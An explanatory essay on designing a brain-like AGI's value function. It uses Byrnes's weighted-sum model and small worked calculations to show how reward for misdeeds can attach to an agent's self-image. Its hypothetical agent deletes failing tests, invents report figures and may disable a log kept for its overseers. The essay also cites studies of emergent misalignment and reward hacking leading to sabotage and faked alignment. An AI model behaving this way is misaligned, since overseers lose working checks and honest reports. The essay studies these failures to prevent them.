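# Designing a brain-like AGI's value function so that its self-model does not absorb reward for misbehaviour

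## What is a brain-like AGI, and how does it learn what to value?

A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn and think by the same principles as the human brain. Researchers who study its safety expect it to use reinforcement learning. A built-in source of reward would mark some moments as good and others as bad, and the system would come to want whatever has tended to accompany the good ones. It would also learn a detailed model of the world, which would include a model of the system itself, since the system is part of the world.

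The self-picture creates a safety problem. If the system cheats on a task and gets rewarded for it, it may come to like that particular act of cheating, or it may come to like being a cheater. Liking being a cheater is much worse, because that preference also applies in situations where the system has never cheated before. The design question is whether engineers could build the part that learns what to want so that reward for a misdeed doesn't also make the system like being one that misbehaves.

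The most detailed account of how such a system might work comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns during the animal's lifetime and a mostly hardwired part that supplies the goals and reward signals. He expects superintelligent AI of this kind in five to 25 years, though he is unsure about both ends of the range. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he also argues that it would be different in kind from today's language models, which he thinks get their abilities overwhelmingly by imitating human text.

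### The parts

Programmers would write the AGI's reward function themselves. Byrnes places its human counterpart in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where innate circuits make pain bad and eating when hungry good. These circuits do not contain goals in the ordinary sense, such as "get out of debt", which are made of concepts a person has learned. But Byrnes argues that every goal traces back to innate reward. He gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program. If its reward function always returned zero, it would make random moves forever and never develop a goal such as fighting for justice.

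The world model learns to represent and predict what happens. It starts out empty, or nearly empty, and fills up with unlabeled features that stand for things like candy, cupboards, Tuesdays and other people. Byrnes warns that engineers might face millions of these features, and that they would keep changing as the system ran. This is a problem for any design that treats some features differently from others, because someone has to find the relevant ones first.

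A thought is the set of features active at one moment. It can include what the agent sees, remembers or intends, so a plan is a thought too. The world model limits which thoughts are possible. For example, someone at a desk in Boston can't sincerely believe they are scuba diving off Madagascar. Many thoughts are still possible within those limits, and the value function gives each thought a score, which Byrnes calls "valence". A thought with a good score persists and can drive action, while one with a bad score is replaced by another thought. If you think of going to the gym and then of going to the café instead, you tend to act on whichever thought scores better.

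### The value function as a sum

How does the value function arrive at a score? In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), Byrnes proposes that it does something close to adding up. Each feature carries a weight, good or bad, that reflects its past history with reward. The score of a thought is the sum of the weights of its features, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is active:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

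Here V is the value of the thought, wᵢ is the weight of feature i and xᵢ is its activation.

Byrnes gives the example of wanting candy from a cupboard while tired. The thought "I'm going to get that candy and eat it" contains eating candy, which has a positive weight, and standing up, which has a negative weight when you're tired. To use invented numbers, eating candy might have a weight of 5 and an activation of 0.8, and standing up a weight of −3 and an activation of 1. The total is then 4 − 3 = 1, so you get up. If the cupboard is locked and you doubt you can open it, then on Byrnes's account the doubt weakens the activation of "me eating candy", because you no longer quite expect it to happen. At an activation of 0.4, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and you stay on the sofa.

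The weights were the same in both cases. The world model predicted whether the plan would work, and the value function only computed a weighted sum, with no understanding of candy or locks. This division of labour lets such a crude calculation steer quite clever behaviour.

An obvious objection is that if you hate something, you will probably enjoy the thought that it's about to end, even though the hated thing is a feature of that thought and ought to lower its score. Byrnes concedes that this looks like a counterexample and replies that features can be subtler than single words. "The thing I hate, as a target of my righteous anger" can be a feature of its own, with a positive weight, alongside the plain version with a negative one. That may well be right, but you can explain any score by inventing a suitable feature, unless something else determines which features exist. Byrnes doesn't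 say what does. He writes that he does not know the details and would not publish them if he did, since they would help people build AGI much more than they would help make it safe.

### How the weights change

Learning starts from a mismatch. The agent has a thought, the value function predicts some amount of reward, and then the actual reward r arrives. The difference is the reward prediction error:

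d = r − V

Every weight then moves in proportion to that error and to how active its feature was:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × d × xᵢ

The learning rate α is a small number that sets how far one experience can shift the weights. The rule follows from the linear sum, because the squared error shrinks fastest when each weight changes in proportion to d times xᵢ.

To keep the candy example simple, we can treat the plan and its outcome as a single thought, with a predicted value of 1. If the candy turns out to be delicious and the reward is 3, the error is 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on eating candy rises by 0.16, from 5 to 5.16, and the weight on standing up rises by 0.2, from −3 to −2.8. The weight on standing up rises more because that feature was more active, even though all the pleasure came from the candy.

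Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which features should change in value after an error. This rule changes the value of every feature that was present, whether or not it caused the reward. Repetition corrects many of the resulting mistakes. If you stand up often enough without getting candy, the weight on standing up falls back down. But the rule can only distinguish two features if one sometimes occurs without the other.

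Byrnes thinks the brain uses a more elaborate version, which he relates to temporal difference learning, a standard method in AI. When no reward is arriving, which is most of the time, the value of the next thought is used in place of the reward, so value passes backwards from one thought to the one before it. If you're cold and go upstairs for a sweater, you get warm only at the end, but the thirty seconds of climbing already feel worthwhile because the thought of the sweater has a good score by then.

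Textbook versions of this method are slow because value moves back only one short step per attempt, yet people can plan a vacation a month ahead without having taken millions of vacations. Byrnes explains this by proposing that some features stay active over time. The thought "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus to the restaurant and still active at the first bite, so a single lunch can be enough to attach value to it.

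The learning also never finishes. Byrnes describes someone who has always loved jazz, becomes depressed, puts on a record and feels nothing. The value function predicted a reward that did not come, so the prediction shrinks, at least for that mood. A brain-like AGI therefore has no finished version that engineers can inspect once and then trust.

### Thoughts with the agent in them

The self-model is the part of the world model that represents the agent, including its body, habits, abilities, and what sort of agent it is. Byrnes argues in *The Active Self* (2024, revised 2026) that the self that seems to make decisions is one learned concept among an enormous number, with about the same standing in the brain's basic machinery as "Taylor Swift" or "lithium ion battery". His view contradicts the human intuition that the self has a special role in controlling what we do.

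The self-model makes two kinds of thought possible. "The feel of the pillow" is about the pillow, and "now solve for x" is about algebra. "Me lying in bed", "here I am at my desk, solving for x" and "I'm terrible at this" all include the agent, seen a bit from the outside. Byrnes calls this second kind self-reflective.

The same value function scores both kinds of thought using the same weighted sum, but the scores can differ because the thoughts activate different features. Byrnes uses this to explain why people endorse some desires and disown others, which psychologists call ego-syntonic and ego-dystonic desires. For a smoker who wants to quit, the thought of a cigarette's taste and the relief it brings scores well, but the thought of being a person who still craves cigarettes scores badly. The smoker therefore wants to smoke but wishes they didn't, and whether they smoke on a given evening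 depends partly on which thought comes up.

Byrnes argues that a hunger striker's wish to eat and wish for freedom both trace back to innate drives, and that the wish for freedom probably traces back to social ones. He rejects the popular view that urges come from a primitive part of the brain while endorsed desires come from reason or one's better self.

A desire that scores well in its self-reflective version can lead to long, careful plans, while a disowned urge mostly leads to quick, simple ones. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (2024, revised 2026), Byrnes gives the example of someone who wants to get out of bed but finds the pillow too soft. Both desires can prompt planning, and the wish to stay in bed can lead the person to think of reasons why five more minutes would be fine. But elaborate planning usually means managing yourself, for instance by promising yourself a mocha at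 the station if you make it there early, which brings the self-model into the thought. If the goal seems bad once the self-model is involved, the planning tends to stop.

This gives the weights on self-model features a lot of influence. In Byrnes's benign example, a person who likes the idea of being honest gives a boost to any plan that fits that picture, including plans they have never tried. He stresses that the boost is marginal and that other features of the plan often matter more. But the same arithmetic can apply to traits other than honesty.

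### How much of this is neuroscience?

Some of this account has scientific support. In *On Valence*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers reports growing acceptance of the idea that good and bad feeling works as a common currency for intuitive decisions in humans and other animals, which fits a single score for each thought. Neuroscience textbooks teach that dopamine neurons signal something like a reward prediction error. Researchers have also found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate aggression, and others that coordinate parenting. Extending this to human social drives is speculative, since the human hypothalamus is nearly impossible to measure at that scale.

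Researchers dispute whether the cortex starts out blank and learns everything within a lifetime. Byrnes thinks it does, and says the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly agrees with him. He expects most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, and cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum to disagree strongly.

The linear sum and the account of self-reflective thoughts are Byrnes's conjectures. He supports them mainly with introspection and with how well they fit everyday psychology. He presents his picture of motivation as his current belief rather than a consensus, and notes that he has worked through his model of the prediction circuit only in his head, without simulating it.

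Whether the human brain has a value function that adds up weighted features matters less for the design than it might seem, because programmers could give an AGI one either way. But nobody knows whether an AGI built that way would be capable enough for anyone to want it.

### Emergent misalignment

An unexpected finding in language models makes the worry about self-models more concrete. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after a model is trained on one narrow kind of misbehaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it then showed a range of disturbing behaviour unrelated to code.

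According to Nature Asia's summary of the paper, the retrained model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. Training with reward produces similar effects. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model learned to exploit flaws in how its coding tasks were scored, then went on to commit sabotage and fake agreement with its trainers' aims.

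A lesson about code may spread to everything else because the model learns something about what kind of character it is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the broad misbehaviour to a representation of a persona that was in the model before the bad training began. If that's right, it looks a lot like a self-model absorbing the reward for a particular act.

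The comparison with language models is only an analogy, and Byrnes warns against drawing conclusions about brain-like AGI from them. He is mostly arguing with people who are reassured by the models' good behaviour, but his warning applies equally to their bad behaviour. The learning rule, however, gives a reason for concern that doesn't depend on language models. It raises the weight of every feature active when an unexpected reward arrives, which can include "I am someone who cuts corners".

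## How can reward for one misdeed change the value of the agent's picture of itself?

Suppose a brain-like AGI is writing software and deletes a test that keeps failing. The test run then shows no failures, and the AGI receives a reward of 1. The thought that led to the deletion contained two features, "delete the failing test" and a self-model feature, "I break rules when it benefits me". How much value does each feature gain from the reward?

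In a simple enough setting, we can use the learning rule to calculate exactly how reward for one misdeed changes the value of the agent's picture of itself. The setting below is an illustration built on Byrnes's weighted sum, but it does not come from Byrnes or from an experiment.

### A small model

Both weights start at 0, both features have an activation of 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first time the agent deletes a test, it expects no reward and gets 1, so the error is 1 and both weights rise to 0.1. The next time, it expects 0.2, so the error is 0.8 and both weights rise to 0.18. The error shrinks by a fifth with each deletion, and the weights level off at 0.5 each, which add up to the reward of 1. The rule splits the credit evenly because the act and the self-description have always occurred together.

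The split is no longer even once the agent finds a second misdeed that brings reward, such as making up a figure in a report. Each misdeed has its own feature, whose weight changes only when the agent commits that misdeed. The self-model feature "I break rules when it brings reward" is active for both, so its weight changes every time the agent commits either one.

Let n be the number of different misdeeds, a the final weight on each act and s the final weight on the self-model feature. If the agent keeps repeating all n misdeeds, learning stops when the weights predict every reward exactly:

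a + s = 1

The self-model weight has changed by the same amount as some act's weight at every step, so it equals all the act weights added together:

s = n × a

Putting the two equations together gives a = 1/(n + 1) and s = n/(n + 1).

Now the agent considers switching off a log that would show its overseers what happened. It has never done this, and the feature for that act has a weight of 0. But if the plan also activates "I break rules when it pays", the plan's value is s.

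| Kinds of misdeed rewarded | Weight on each act | Weight on the self-model feature | Value of an untried misdeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 10/11 | 10/11 |

Absorption is the value that the self-model feature gains, and spillover is the value that reaches the untried act. If the honest alternative to switching off the log has a value of 0.6, the agent leaves the log alone after being rewarded for one kind of misdeed but switches it off after being rewarded for two, even though it has never been rewarded for tampering with logs.

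The rewards don't force this outcome. A weight of 1 on every act and 0 on the self-model feature would predict them just as well, with no spillover. So would a weight of 1 on the self-model feature and 0 on every act. The learning rule ends up between these extremes because it is a form of gradient descent, which nudges weights in whatever direction reduces the error. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) proves that, in linear systems, gradient descent from zero converges to the solution with the smallest norm, which here means the smallest sum of squared weights. With ten misdeeds, that sum is 10 if all the value is on the acts, 1 if it is all on the self-model feature, and about 0.91 for the split in the table. Most of the value ends up on the self-model feature because its single weight helps predict the reward for all ten misdeeds.

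*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) gives the same result for linear models, along with evidence that a small norm is a poor predictor of how well a model does on new cases. So there is no special reason to think the smallest solution is right about the log. The result also depends on the sum being linear, since the 2018 proof doesn't fully extend to nonlinear systems.

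Spillover can be larger than the table shows. If the agent fully learns each misdeed, then drops it and moves on to another, the self-model weight rises to 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8, because each new misdeed adds half the difference between the current weight and 1. After ten misdeeds, it is above 0.99.

Unrewarded misdeeds lower the self-model feature's weight again, but slowly. Suppose one misdeed always brings a reward of 1, another always brings 0, and the agent keeps trying both. The weights settle at 2/3 for the rewarded act, −1/3 for the unrewarded act, and 1/3 for the self-model feature. A third, untried misdeed would still start with a value of 1/3. The agent also had to commit the second misdeed to learn that it brings no reward, which is too late if that misdeed was switching off the log.

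### When the assumptions fail

In this model, the self-model feature is active when the reward arrives. If the agent were instead thinking only about the code, the self-model weight would stay at 0 and the weight on deleting tests would rise to 1. The agent would become very keen on deleting tests but no keener on anything else. That would still be a fault, but a narrow one that overseers could notice and correct.

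It is hard to say how often this would happen. If Byrnes is right that elaborate planning usually involves the self-model, a misdeed that takes a week to prepare is more likely to involve it than a careless shortcut is. The planned misdeed is probably also more worrying.

The model also assumes that the world model activates the same feature for the untried act. If the agent thinks of switching off the log as routine maintenance, the plan has a value of 0, however much the agent likes breaking rules. But once the agent realises that switching off the log would break a rule, the plan's value jumps to 1/2 or more without any new reward. A more capable world model would presumably make such connections more often, since a large part of what a world model does is find what different situations have in common. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a persona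 representation in language models that is perhaps the closest known analogue to a feature shared by many kinds of misdeed.

Activation can also be partial. Suppose "I break rules when it pays" is only half active whenever the agent collects its rewards, but fully active when it considers the log. After one kind of misdeed, the untried act has a value of 0.4, which is a little lower than before. After ten kinds, it has a value of about 1.43, more than any misdeed has earned. A half-active feature needs a larger weight to contribute the same amount to the prediction, and full activation then multiplies that larger weight. So an agent whose picture of itself is only partly active while it misbehaves isn't necessarily safer.

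### Timing and priors

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* lists three influences on where credit goes: timing, priors and what Byrnes calls "finders keepers". He uses them to explain whether an agent would come to want the reward signal itself (wireheading), but they also apply to the self-model.

Credit may go mainly to whatever was active just before the reward prediction error. Byrnes points out that this makes the reward signal itself a poor candidate for credit, as it doesn't come before the error. By the same logic, the thought "I got away with that" comes too late to receive credit for the reward, but the thought "I'm the kind of agent that would do this" can receive it if it occurs while the agent hesitates over the deletion.

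But lateness may not protect the self-model for long. Value also passes backwards, so repeated success would raise the value of the planning stage, including any picture of the agent in it. Many reinforcement learning programs also replay stored experiences and learn from them again. If a brain-like AGI did that, and the replayed memory included the agent admiring its own cunning, the self-model could gain value during the replay.

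A prior here is a built-in bias about which kinds of feature receive credit. Rats easily learn to feel sick at a taste that came before vomiting, and to freeze at a sound that came before a shock, but they struggle to learn the opposite pairings. Byrnes suggests that the brain may favour simple functions of sensory input over abstract understanding, other things being equal, though he says he is confused about how this works.

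Such a bias would reduce the credit that goes to "I break rules when it pays", which is a very abstract feature. It might not help much, though, because an AGI's misdeeds would often be abstract too. Deleting a failing test is much more abstract than a taste or a sound, so the bias could weaken the credit to the act as well as to the self-model.

### Finders keepers and blocking

"Finders keepers" means that the first feature to predict a reward tends to keep the credit. Byrnes gives the example of a child who learns that eating candy predicts a certain reward, and later learns that certain neural signals predict the same reward. This doesn't make the child want the neural signals, because the thought of candy already predicts the reward, leaving no prediction error to learn from.

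Byrnes relates this to blocking, an effect known from experiments on animal learning. In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, a 1967 symposium paper, Kamin describes training hungry rats to press a bar for food, then playing them a three-minute signal that ended in a brief electric shock. Rats stop pressing during a signal they have learned to fear, so Kamin measured their fear by dividing the number of presses during the signal by the total for the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the signal makes no difference, and a ratio near 0 means the rat has almost stopped pressing.

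Kamin gave one group of rats eight shocks, each after a noise and a light together. When he tested them with the light alone, their median ratio was 0.05, so they clearly feared it. A second group had the same eight trials after 16 trials in which only the noise came before the shock. Their ratio for the light was 0.45. Rats that had never had the light paired with a shock scored 0.44, so the second group had learned essentially nothing about the light from its eight pairings with shock.

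Swapping the roles of noise and light also produced blocking. In a companion report, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, Kamin found that blocking held even after 24 trials with the noise and light together. With four earlier noise trials instead of 16, blocking was partial and the ratio was 0.26.

The rats did notice the light, although Kamin first suspected that they didn't. Across 153 rats trained on the noise, the median ratio went from 0.02 to 0.15 when the light first appeared alongside it, so the rats had registered something about the change. When the light meant that no shock was coming, they began to learn this after a single trial. This matters for the self-model because a feature can be active, and even noticed, and still gain no value.

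The small model's learning rule produces the same effect. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* explains this for the Rescorla–Wagner model, the standard psychological version of the rule. All the cues share one prediction error, so if the noise already predicts the shock, no error is left and the light gains no predictive value.

A brain-like AGI might learn that deleting tests earns reward before it has any concept of itself as a rule-breaker. The act's weight would then already be 1 when the self-model feature first appeared, so the prediction error would be 0 and the self-model feature would gain no weight.

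However, that protects the self-model only from rewards the agent already expects. If the agent then discovers that made-up figures also earn reward, and thinks of itself as a rule-breaker from the first attempt, the new error of 1 splits evenly and the self-model weight rises to 1/2. A larger reward than usual for deleting tests would also create an error, and the self-model feature would absorb part of it. Finders keepers can also keep value on the self-model. If the agent already values being a rule-breaker at 1, each new misdeed that earns a reward of 1 produces no error, so all the value stays on the self-model.

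Psychologists disagree about how reliable blocking is in animals. Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016), in *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect*, reported 15 failures to replicate it. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, replied that their methods differed from Kamin's in important ways, including how noticeable and how independent the stimuli were. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* also found no blocking in healthy adults tested in a virtual maze, and cites an argument that blocking should be weak or absent when the cues are similar.

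This dispute matters more for claims about brains than for an AGI whose programmers chose the weighted sum and the shared error, because blocking in that AGI follows from the arithmetic. But the dispute is a reason not to assume that a system copied more closely from the brain would have the same protection.

### Do people's views of themselves change with prediction errors?

There is good evidence that how people feel about themselves depends on prediction errors. In *Neural and computational processes underlying dynamic changes in self-esteem*, Will, Rutledge and colleagues (2017) had 40 people upload personal profiles and told them that 184 strangers had rated them. In the brain scanner, participants saw each stranger's name, guessed whether that person liked them, and then saw a thumbs up or thumbs down. A computer had generated all the ratings. The strangers were in four colour-coded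 groups that approved 85%, 70%, 30% and 15% of the time, so some verdicts were more surprising than others.

After every two or three verdicts, the participants rated how good they felt about themselves at that moment. Their self-esteem rose most after approval from the group that rarely gave it, and fell most after disapproval from the group that usually approved. A model based on prediction errors fitted the ratings better than one based only on whether the verdict was good or bad, and explained about 32% of the variation in a typical participant's ratings. Results from a control task, in which participants watched someone else being judged, indicated that the changes in self-esteem were specific to judgements of oneself.

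This falls short of showing that reward for a misdeed raises the value of being a wrongdoer. Nobody in the experiment did anything wrong. The reward was approval of the person, whereas in the deleted-test example the agent is rewarded for an act while its self-model feature merely happens to be active. The participants also reported a general feeling of worth, which can rise without making any particular trait, such as dishonesty, more attractive. The experiment did not measure whether they would act differently afterwards.

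The effect was also brief. In the fitted model, each verdict kept about 65% of its influence from one trial to the next, so about 8% was left after six more trials. The researchers describe self-esteem as depending on roughly the last six appraisals. Absorption, by contrast, changes a weight, and the change lasts until new errors reverse it.

A follow-up suggests that one error can change different parts of a person's self-view at different rates. Will, Moutoussis and colleagues (2020), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underpinning aberrant social learning in young adults with low self-esteem*, gave a similar task to 30 people with very low self-esteem and 31 with very high self-esteem. The low-self-esteem group was slower to revise its expectations of being liked, with a median learning rate of 0.01 against 0.05, yet its feelings of self-worth fluctuated more. Across all participants, how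 fast someone revised their expectations was unrelated to how strongly the errors changed their self-worth. The small model gives every feature the same learning rate, which may not be true of human self-evaluation.

Spillover itself has better support, though from an experiment that did not involve the self. In *Efficiency and prioritization of inference-based credit assignment*, Moran, Dayan and Dolan (2021) taught 40 participants the favourite animal and vegetable of each of four people shown in pictures. Each animal and vegetable was the favourite of two people. The participants then chose between people, and the chosen person's animal and vegetable each paid either £1 or nothing.

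Suppose a participant chose a woman who liked monkeys, and the monkey paid. If the next choice was between a man who also liked monkeys and a child who shared nothing with the woman, the participant was more likely to pick the man than if the monkey had paid nothing. The man gained value from the reward for choosing the woman because both liked monkeys. The woman also gained some value directly, much as the act and the self-model feature both gain value in the small model.

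The participants had memorised the favourites perfectly beforehand, and the animals and vegetables did determine the payments, so it was sensible to generalise. An AGI that had been rewarded for ten kinds of rule-breaking might be just as sensible to guess that an eleventh would be rewarded too. Its designers would object to the resulting behaviour even if the guess was right.

In some trials the experimenters hid the first item behind a curtain, so participants could work out what it was only after they saw the second. The hidden item still got about as much credit as usual, while the visible one got less. An agent also has to infer a feature like "I break rules when it benefits me", and at least in people, having to infer a feature doesn't seem to stop it from receiving credit.

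## Can the value function be barred from reading features of the self-model?

A read mask stops the value function from taking certain features as input. If engineers masked the feature "I break rules when it benefits me", it would stay in the world model, so the agent could still know that it deletes tests, predict that it will do so again and answer questions about it. But the feature would not affect a plan's score, and reward could not attach value to it.

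### How a mask would work

The mask gives each feature a number mᵢ, which is 0 for a barred feature and 1 for a permitted one. The value of a thought becomes:

V = m₁w₁x₁ + m₂w₂x₂ + … + mₙwₙxₙ

The learning rule includes the same factor, so the weight of a barred feature never changes. In the deleted-test example, the act would receive all the value, and the value of switching off the log would stay at 0 no matter how many other misdeeds had earned reward.

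In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes suggests a similar restriction for a single feature. He proposes that engineers guard against wireheading by finding the representation of the reward signal in the world model and locking its desirability at neutral. Locking a feature's weight at zero has the same effect as not reading the feature. He also thinks that some of the brain's predictors, such as those in the amygdala, can't read abstract features.

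To build a mask, engineers first have to find the features to block. For a concept like candy, they could show the system pictures with and without it and see which features respond. Features for character are harder to find because of what Byrnes calls the first-person problem. If engineers show the system a film of Alice deceiving Bob, the features that respond may represent deception by Alice, and "I deceive people" may be a different feature. To find the first-person feature, they might have to let the system deceive someone and label the thought it had at the time.

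The designers would then have to keep finding new self-model features, because a brain-like AGI never stops learning and its value function can read each new feature until someone bars it. In the small model, a new self-model feature that accompanies a new misdeed gains nearly half of its eventual value from the first three rewards, so a monthly update of the mask could easily come too late.

Barring a feature late can also lead the value function to relearn the old lesson through other features. Suppose the agent has fully learned two kinds of misdeed, so the self-model feature has a weight of 2/3 and each act has a weight of 1/3. When engineers bar the self-model feature, the predicted value of each misdeed falls from 1 to 1/3. The next time a misdeed is rewarded, the prediction error is therefore 2/3, which the learning rule divides among whatever permitted features are active.

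### Byrnes's two-layer value function

Byrnes also describes a design that uses a short list of everything the final score may depend on, rather than a mask over what the value function may not read. Experience trains a few dozen "assessment functions", which each make one prediction about a thought, such as how likely it is to lead to eating lots of food. A simple function then combines these predictions into a score.

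Byrnes thinks human and animal brains do something like this, with predictions about whether to tense up, salivate, laugh or cringe. The hypothalamus and brainstem add points to plans that involve a lot of food when you're hungry, and subtract points from them when you're too full. A one-layer system could learn this from reward alone, but it would need more trial and error.

Byrnes likes the design because people could understand the final function and change it instantly. He compares this to steering a car, where the wheels have to respond as soon as you turn the steering wheel. He admits he has no specific plan for which assessments to use or how to train them.

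The two layers would not prevent absorption by themselves, because each assessment still learns from thoughts that contain the self-model. Suppose one assessment, T, predicts whether a plan will get the task done, and another, R, predicts whether it will break a rule. The programmers set the final score to T − 2R. After the agent has been rewarded for two kinds of misdeed, T scores the untried plan to switch off the log at 2/3, by the same arithmetic as before. If R scores the plan at 0.5, the total is −1/3, and the agent leaves the log on. The self-model feature has still absorbed value, but only inside T, where R can outweigh it and engineers can see which assessment makes the plan attractive.

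The example also gives a reason not to use one mask for the whole system. R needs features like "I break rules when it pays" to recognise a misdeed the agent has never tried. Engineers could hide this feature from T but not from R. Byrnes doesn't propose this combination, and it would work only if R were accurate. If people trained R by labelling the violations they noticed, it might learn to predict getting caught.

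### Which parts of the self-model to bar

"Me eating candy" is also a self-model feature, and it supplies the desire in the candy example. If engineers barred the value function from reading any feature that represents the agent, the agent would stop wanting candy and would lose most of its motivation to act. It could still like the idea of working software, but the thought "I'm going to fix this bug" would add nothing to a plan's score.

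So engineers would have to choose which parts of the self-model to bar:

| Part of the self-model | Example | What the agent loses if engineers bar it |
|---|---|---|
| Body | "My gripper is overheating" | Much of its reluctance to damage itself |
| Abilities | "I can open this lock" | Any liking for its own competence, though the world model can still judge whether a plan will work |
| Future | "Me eating candy" | Most ordinary wants |
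| Character | "I break rules when it pays" | Any liking or dislike for being a certain kind of agent, including an honest one |

It seems sensible to bar the value function from reading the self-model's character features and let it read the rest, but a learned world model may not keep character separate. On Byrnes's account, the self is one learned concept among many, so nothing in the architecture labels a feature as belonging to the self, let alone to its character. The world model forms whatever features help it predict.

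Some of those features will belong in more than one row of the table. "I can get past the checks" describes an ability, but it could be active during almost every hidden misdeed. "Me with the task finished and nobody asking questions" describes a future. "I'm resourceful" might be active when the agent finds a clever honest solution and when it cheats. If engineers bar that feature, the agent loses some of its motivation to find such solutions, but if they permit it, cheating can make the feature more attractive.

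Some evidence suggests that this problem gets easier as systems improve. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that more capable language models keep attributes better separated in their internal representations, so removing one loses less of the others. A capable world model might likewise have a feature for dishonesty that is well separated from its other features. However, the paper covers removing labelled attributes from language models, and a trait in an agent's self-model may be harder to isolate.

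### Proxy features

Engineers might find and bar the feature "I break rules when it pays" but leave "I can get past the checks" permitted. The second feature would then be a proxy feature, a permitted feature that is active in much the same situations as a barred one. How much protection would the bar still provide?

Let the proxy have an activation of c during every misdeed, including the untried one. Each act feature still has an activation of 1. If a is the final weight on each of n acts and p is the final weight on the proxy, learning stops when every reward is predicted exactly:

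a + cp = 1

The proxy's weight changes whenever any of the n acts earns an unexpected reward, but by only c times as much as the act's weight does. Its final weight is therefore:

p = c × n × a

Together these give a = 1/(1 + nc²). The plan to switch off the log activates the proxy at c, so its value is cp, or:

spillover = nc²/(1 + nc²)

| Kinds of misdeed rewarded | No mask | Mask, proxy at 0.9 | Mask, proxy at 0.5 | Mask, proxy at 0.1 |
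|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.09 |

With a close proxy, the mask helps very little. If leaving the log on has a value of 0.6, the agent switches it off after being rewarded for two kinds of misdeed, just as it would with no mask. With a proxy at 0.5, the agent switches it off after seven kinds. This is an improvement, but it only delays the problem in an agent that keeps finding new ways to cheat.

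The effects of weak proxies also add up. With k proxies of equal activation c, kc² replaces c² in the formula, so four proxies at 0.5 produce as much spillover as the unmasked self-model feature, and so do 25 at 0.2. In a world model with millions of features, it wouldn't be surprising to find 25 that are slightly active whenever the agent breaks a rule.

A proxy does less damage if it is also active during ordinary work that earns no reward. With two rewarded misdeeds, two kinds of unrewarded work and a proxy active at 0.9 in all four, spillover falls from 0.62 to 0.38. But most honest work would presumably earn some reward, and the proxy would gain value from that too.

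### Why proxies are likely

Situations in which an agent gets away with cheating tend to resemble one another. A rule stands between the agent and a reward, and nobody is checking. A world model learns to represent such regularities, so it will probably have many features that overlap with "I break rules when it benefits me".

Statisticians call a version of this problem omitted-variable bias. When an analysis leaves out a variable, part of that variable's effect is attributed to the variables correlated with it. Suppose both schooling and ability raise wages, and people with more ability stay in school longer. If you leave out ability, the estimated effect of schooling will include some of the effect of ability. The overestimate equals the effect of ability on wages multiplied by how much ability rises with each year of schooling.

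The parallel isn't exact. In the small model, the act features alone could predict every reward, so the proxy isn't needed. It gains value anyway because the learning rule gives credit to everything active at the time.

In machine learning, "fairness through unawareness" is the idea that a model can't discriminate by race or gender if it never sees them. This fails when the remaining inputs reveal the hidden ones. A bank that hides applicants' ethnicity from its lending model but includes their postcodes may get much the same decisions as if it had included ethnicity. A read mask applies the same idea to the agent's view of itself, so it fails when the features the value function can still read reveal the masked ones.

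### Erasing a concept from every feature

Concept erasure is stronger than hiding one feature because it edits all the features so that a reader can't recover the concept from any combination of them. *LEACE* (2023), by researchers at EleutherAI and several other institutions, gives a method for doing this for linear readers.

"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" proves that no linear predictor can detect a concept if, and only if, every feature has the same average when the concept is present as when it is absent. LEACE is a formula for making these averages equal while changing the features as little as possible. It works because a linear predictor uses a weighted sum of the features, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. If the features' averages match, the predictor's average output matches too, whatever the weights are.

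This suits Byrnes's value function unusually well, since that is also a weighted sum. If engineers erased "I break rules when it benefits me" from everything the value function reads, learning could not give rule-breaking thoughts a higher average value than other thoughts, at least on the data used for the erasure. The erasure also covers proxies, including ones nobody has identified.

But an average does little to constrain the score of any particular thought. The value function could still score deleting tests very highly if it scored some other misdeed very low. The guarantee also doesn't cover switching off the log if that wasn't among the examples used to fit the erasure.

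Learning after erasure can undo much of its benefit, as an experiment in the LEACE paper shows. The researchers erased gender from numerical features that the language model BERT had produced from short biographies. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession from these features fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often it recognised their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited features, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two-thirds of the improvement. A value function that keeps learning is much more like the refitted classifier than the original one.

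This was possible because equal averages across everyone don't guarantee equal treatment within each profession. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when the barred concept is correlated with a useful quality, an erasure that equalises the overall averages must either destroy the linear signal for that quality or leave the concept detectable among cases that share the quality.

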